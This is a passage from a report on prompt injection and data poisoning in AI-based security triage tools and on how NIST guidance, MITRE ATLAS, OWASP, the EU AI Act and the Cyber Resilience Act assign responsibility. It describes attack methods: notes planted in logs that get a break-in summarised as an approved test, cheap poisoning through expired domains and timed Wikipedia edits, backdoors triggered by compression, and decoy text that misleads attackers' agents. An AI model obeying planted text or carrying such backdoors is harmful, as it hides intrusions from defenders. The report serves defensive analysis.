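David C argues that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches developers adopted safer defaults that made it rare on websites. Those defaults rely on a boundary between commands and data, which language models lack. Markers, detectors and training can only try to add one. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

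Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but they think a system with a narrow task can stay secure even if its model is vulnerable. The improvement in models during 2026 also helps, because an attack that works once in 200 attempts is much less useful than one that works every time, especially if each failure may alert the defenders.

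Both sides would rather restrict a system than trust its model, and David C recommends both CaMeL and the work by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. They disagree mostly about how much risk remains, which for security tools depends on the attacker's goal. An agent with few permissions and a fixed procedure can be quite safe against planted commands. Alert triage is already a narrow task, and narrowing it further doesn't help, because the model still has to judge an intruder's text and one wrong word in its verdict is enough for the intruder to succeed.

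More capable models may also reduce that problem, since they can compare a false note with the rest of the evidence. But if nothing in the log contradicts the note, even they need other records, such as the team's list of approved security tests.

### Misleading an attacker's agent

Some attackers now use AI agents to break into systems, and defenders can exploit the same weakness in those agents, which have to read what they find there. *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports on deceptive text that leads such agents to decoys and dead ends. In tests, this text reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

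If both figures describe the same test, the lower success rate explains most of the increase in cost. Cutting success by 91% means an attacker needs about 11 times as many attempts for each success. Each attempt would also have to cost about twice as much to explain the rest, perhaps because the agent spends time on fake targets. The 91% is the best result, so the usual benefit is presumably smaller.

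Decoy text can be useful without working every time, because an attacker's agent that ignores one decoy may still be misled by the next. Most defences need to be more reliable, since a triage tool misled by a single false note may miss a break-in. But decoys can also mislead the defenders' own agents when those agents examine the same computers. A team would need a list of its decoys so that ordinary software could filter them out of the evidence before its own model reads it.

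The benefit may not last, because training that makes models better at ignoring planted text also protects the agents that attackers use, and attackers can choose the most resistant model.

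## What standards and laws ask of makers and users

Official documents only partly specify who must build these defences into a tool and pay for them. As of December 2026, the detailed advice on poisoning and prompt injection is voluntary. The EU has binding rules that cover such attacks, but most don't apply until December 2027, and the rule that explicitly names the attacks probably excludes most security products.

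### NIST's voluntary advice

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST, whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of attack a number and describes the known defences and their limits. It lists indirect prompt injection under three kinds of harm, because the attack can stop a model from working, corrupt its output or leak private data. The weapons request in the Hades malware was an example of the first kind, and a planted note that gets a break-in described as routine traffic is an example of the second.

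They suggest that designers assume an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, as every triage tool does. They recommend considering designs such as CaMeL's, which uses several models with different permissions.

They also cite theoretical results that limit what any standard could require. If a model has even a tiny chance of an unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack. Other researchers have designed backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody has shown that they are practical. If they are practical, buyers could not prove by testing that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

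Teams that run models on their own computers often use a compressed version, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once someone compresses it, so teams should test the version they will run.

None of this creates a legal duty, and following it does not give a company a legal defence. By design, the taxonomy also does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept.

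Hamin (2026) and four co-authors released a draft of the next edition on November 9, with comments due by December 18. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. (NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, in its titles.)

NIST is also writing a guide that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), last December, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The guide treats securing AI systems and using AI for defence as separate areas. A triage tool falls under both, so its owner would have to combine the two sets of advice.

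NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. It announced, in November, the report from a NIST workshop on AI incidents that more than 400 people attended in May 2026.

### The joint guidance on training data

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It advises them to sign the original data and every later revision, and to keep a record of changes that nobody can secretly rewrite. It also advises them to verify the database's certificate before each training run and abandon the run if the check fails.

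The agencies want the same protection for user feedback that enters a model. In a security operations centre, that would include analysts' verdicts on old alerts. A signature on a closed ticket would show who closed it, and would at least help a team find every verdict from a stolen analyst account.

Standards treat data from the open web as a serious threat because poisoning it can be cheap. Many training datasets are lists of links, and some of the linked domains have expired. Anyone can buy those domains and change what the links lead to. Buying enough of them to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes only $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving editors no time to undo the change. By one estimate, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

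Under the guidance, companies that build large models should make every effort to filter out malicious data, but the agencies call this a "best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe exact methods. Buyers should ask for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, and be cautious with a model that lacks one. The word "known" weakens that certificate a lot, since a developer who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

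Two of the recommendations look weak for security tools. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. The agencies say this works only if there are few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that even a few hundred stayed effective as the clean data grew. The other is a rule of thumb that sudden changes in a model's performance suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest ordinary drift. If an intruder caused odd but harmless alerts for several weeks, the resulting change would look like drift, and a backdoor might not change the measured performance.

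### Recording an attack with ATLAS and OWASP

In *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, Cheah (2026) urges security teams to explore the new frameworks for AI attacks. Two of the best known are ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of attack techniques and real cases, including the 2019 Cylance bypass. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks for people who build applications.

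A team can use these lists to describe an incident in terms that other teams will recognise:

| What happened | NIST's 2025 taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log field misleads a summary | Indirect prompt injection | LLM prompt injection, indirect | Prompt injection |
| False labels enter the training data | Data poisoning | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning |
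| A downloaded model has a backdoor | Model poisoning | AI supply chain compromise | Supply chain |
| A tool retrieves a false threat report | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses |

As the last row shows, two teams could count the same incident differently, because NIST files a poisoned knowledge base under prompt injection while others call it data poisoning. The names also describe the technique, not its effect, so an entry for "prompt injection" should also record which verdict changed, what the tool did next, and the exact text the model read.

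Neither list assigns legal responsibility, but OWASP's has a separate entry, "excessive agency", for tools with more permissions or freedom than they need. This entry at least distinguishes a weakness in the model from a decision by the people who set up the tool.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The technical measures must, "where appropriate", address data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

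The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. A false note in a log clearly fits that description, although it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The article also requires makers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions, a problem similar to that of the wrongly closed tickets.

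The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A user that substantially modifies such a system can become its provider and take over the maker's duties. This could matter to the many security teams that customise their tools.

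These requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and most security products probably don't qualify. The closest high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water or important digital networks. According to Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A triage tool at a power company would therefore normally fall outside the category, even if a missed alert could contribute to a blackout.

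Some cases are doubtful. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't override its articles. The word "solely" might also exclude an agent that both responds to intrusions and manages a power station's equipment. A security tool can also qualify as high-risk through a different category. Software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour to find insider threats might qualify under the employment rules, and a police tool that assesses the reliability of evidence might qualify under the law enforcement rules.

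The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the stand-alone systems described above, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they apply from August 2, 2028.

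### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter more for security products, because it covers hardware and software whether or not they use AI. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* describes three tiers of products. The middle tier, "important" products, has two classes, and many security tools belong to one of them:

| Tier | Examples | Who checks the product before sale |
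|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The maker |
| Important, class I | Central log systems that analyse security events, antivirus programs | The maker if it fully follows recognised EU standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that detect or prevent intrusions | An outside body or an EU certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or EU certification if the Commission requires it |

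A product's class depends on its core function. A log system with a built-in AI summary would be in class I because it is a log system. A separate program that only summarises exported alerts might be classed as ordinary, although the same planted text could distort the summaries from both.

The Act covers a product's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker is responsible for the software. A triage service that customers use only through a website may not be covered. A team that builds a tool only for its own use doesn't put a product on the market, so it has no outside maker to hold responsible.

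The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and makers must fix new ones without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

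Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that these duties cover products already on the market. They continue after a maker stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Makers don't have to search their old products for problems, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the time limit for reporting.

### A misled summary under these rules

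Suppose a company buys a log system with an AI summary feature. An intruder attacks the company's website and writes in the requested URL that the attack is part of an approved test. The summary repeats this claim as fact, the analyst closes the alert, and the intruder gets in.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The summary feature seems to meet this definition, but so would almost any product in which a language model reads outsiders' text. A strict ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could then keep all of these products off the market. Regulators are unlikely to want that, and the Act ties the requirement to the maker's own assessment of the risks. A maker could argue that the weakness is a known limit of language models, that it explained this in the manual, and that the customer should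 not have closed an alert because of a summary.

That argument is stronger where the maker could have designed the tool better, for example if it mixed log fields with its instructions, gave no warning about untrusted text, or hid the original log line from the analyst. The customer usually can't change any of these. But a better design may not fix the fault, since labelled fields and a warning barely protected summaries from false authority in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

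The customer knows things the maker doesn't, such as whether anyone approved a security test that day, and decides whether a summary is enough to close an alert. David C's advice to plan for the worst the model might do puts much of the burden on the customer, but the customer can follow it only if the maker discloses the limit. From December 2027, the Act will require makers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks.

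It would be sensible to make the maker responsible for how the tool handles untrusted text and the customer responsible for what depends on the tool's summaries. No document discussed here divides responsibility that clearly. For now, companies mostly use their own criteria, as Microsoft did when it decided not to immediately change the long name fields in Windows.

It is just as unclear whether the maker must report the break-in. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough, so Neaves's tests would not have triggered the duty. In this example the intruder did use the weakness, but the maker may never see the customer's logs, and the customer may assume the false summary is an ordinary mistake. The Act does not require the customer to tell the maker.

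The incident might instead count as severe. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data or involve malicious code in a product. If planted text led an agent to run an intruder's program, the case for reporting would be strong. A false sentence in a summary is harder to classify, but the Act also counts incidents that affect a product's ability to protect important data or functions, and detecting attacks is arguably such a function for a log system.

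The deadline for the final report is hard to apply to prompt injection, because nobody has a complete fix for it. Under the Act, a "mitigating measure" can also start the 14 days, so adding a warning to the prompt might be enough even if the attack still often worked. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act in July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this guidance isn't binding, though authorities will probably consult it.

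Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, expect the reporting duties to increase the pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities. A single fix is unlikely to be enough for planted text. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. That would require work from both maker and customer, because usually only the maker can update the product, and often only the customer can tell that a summary was false.
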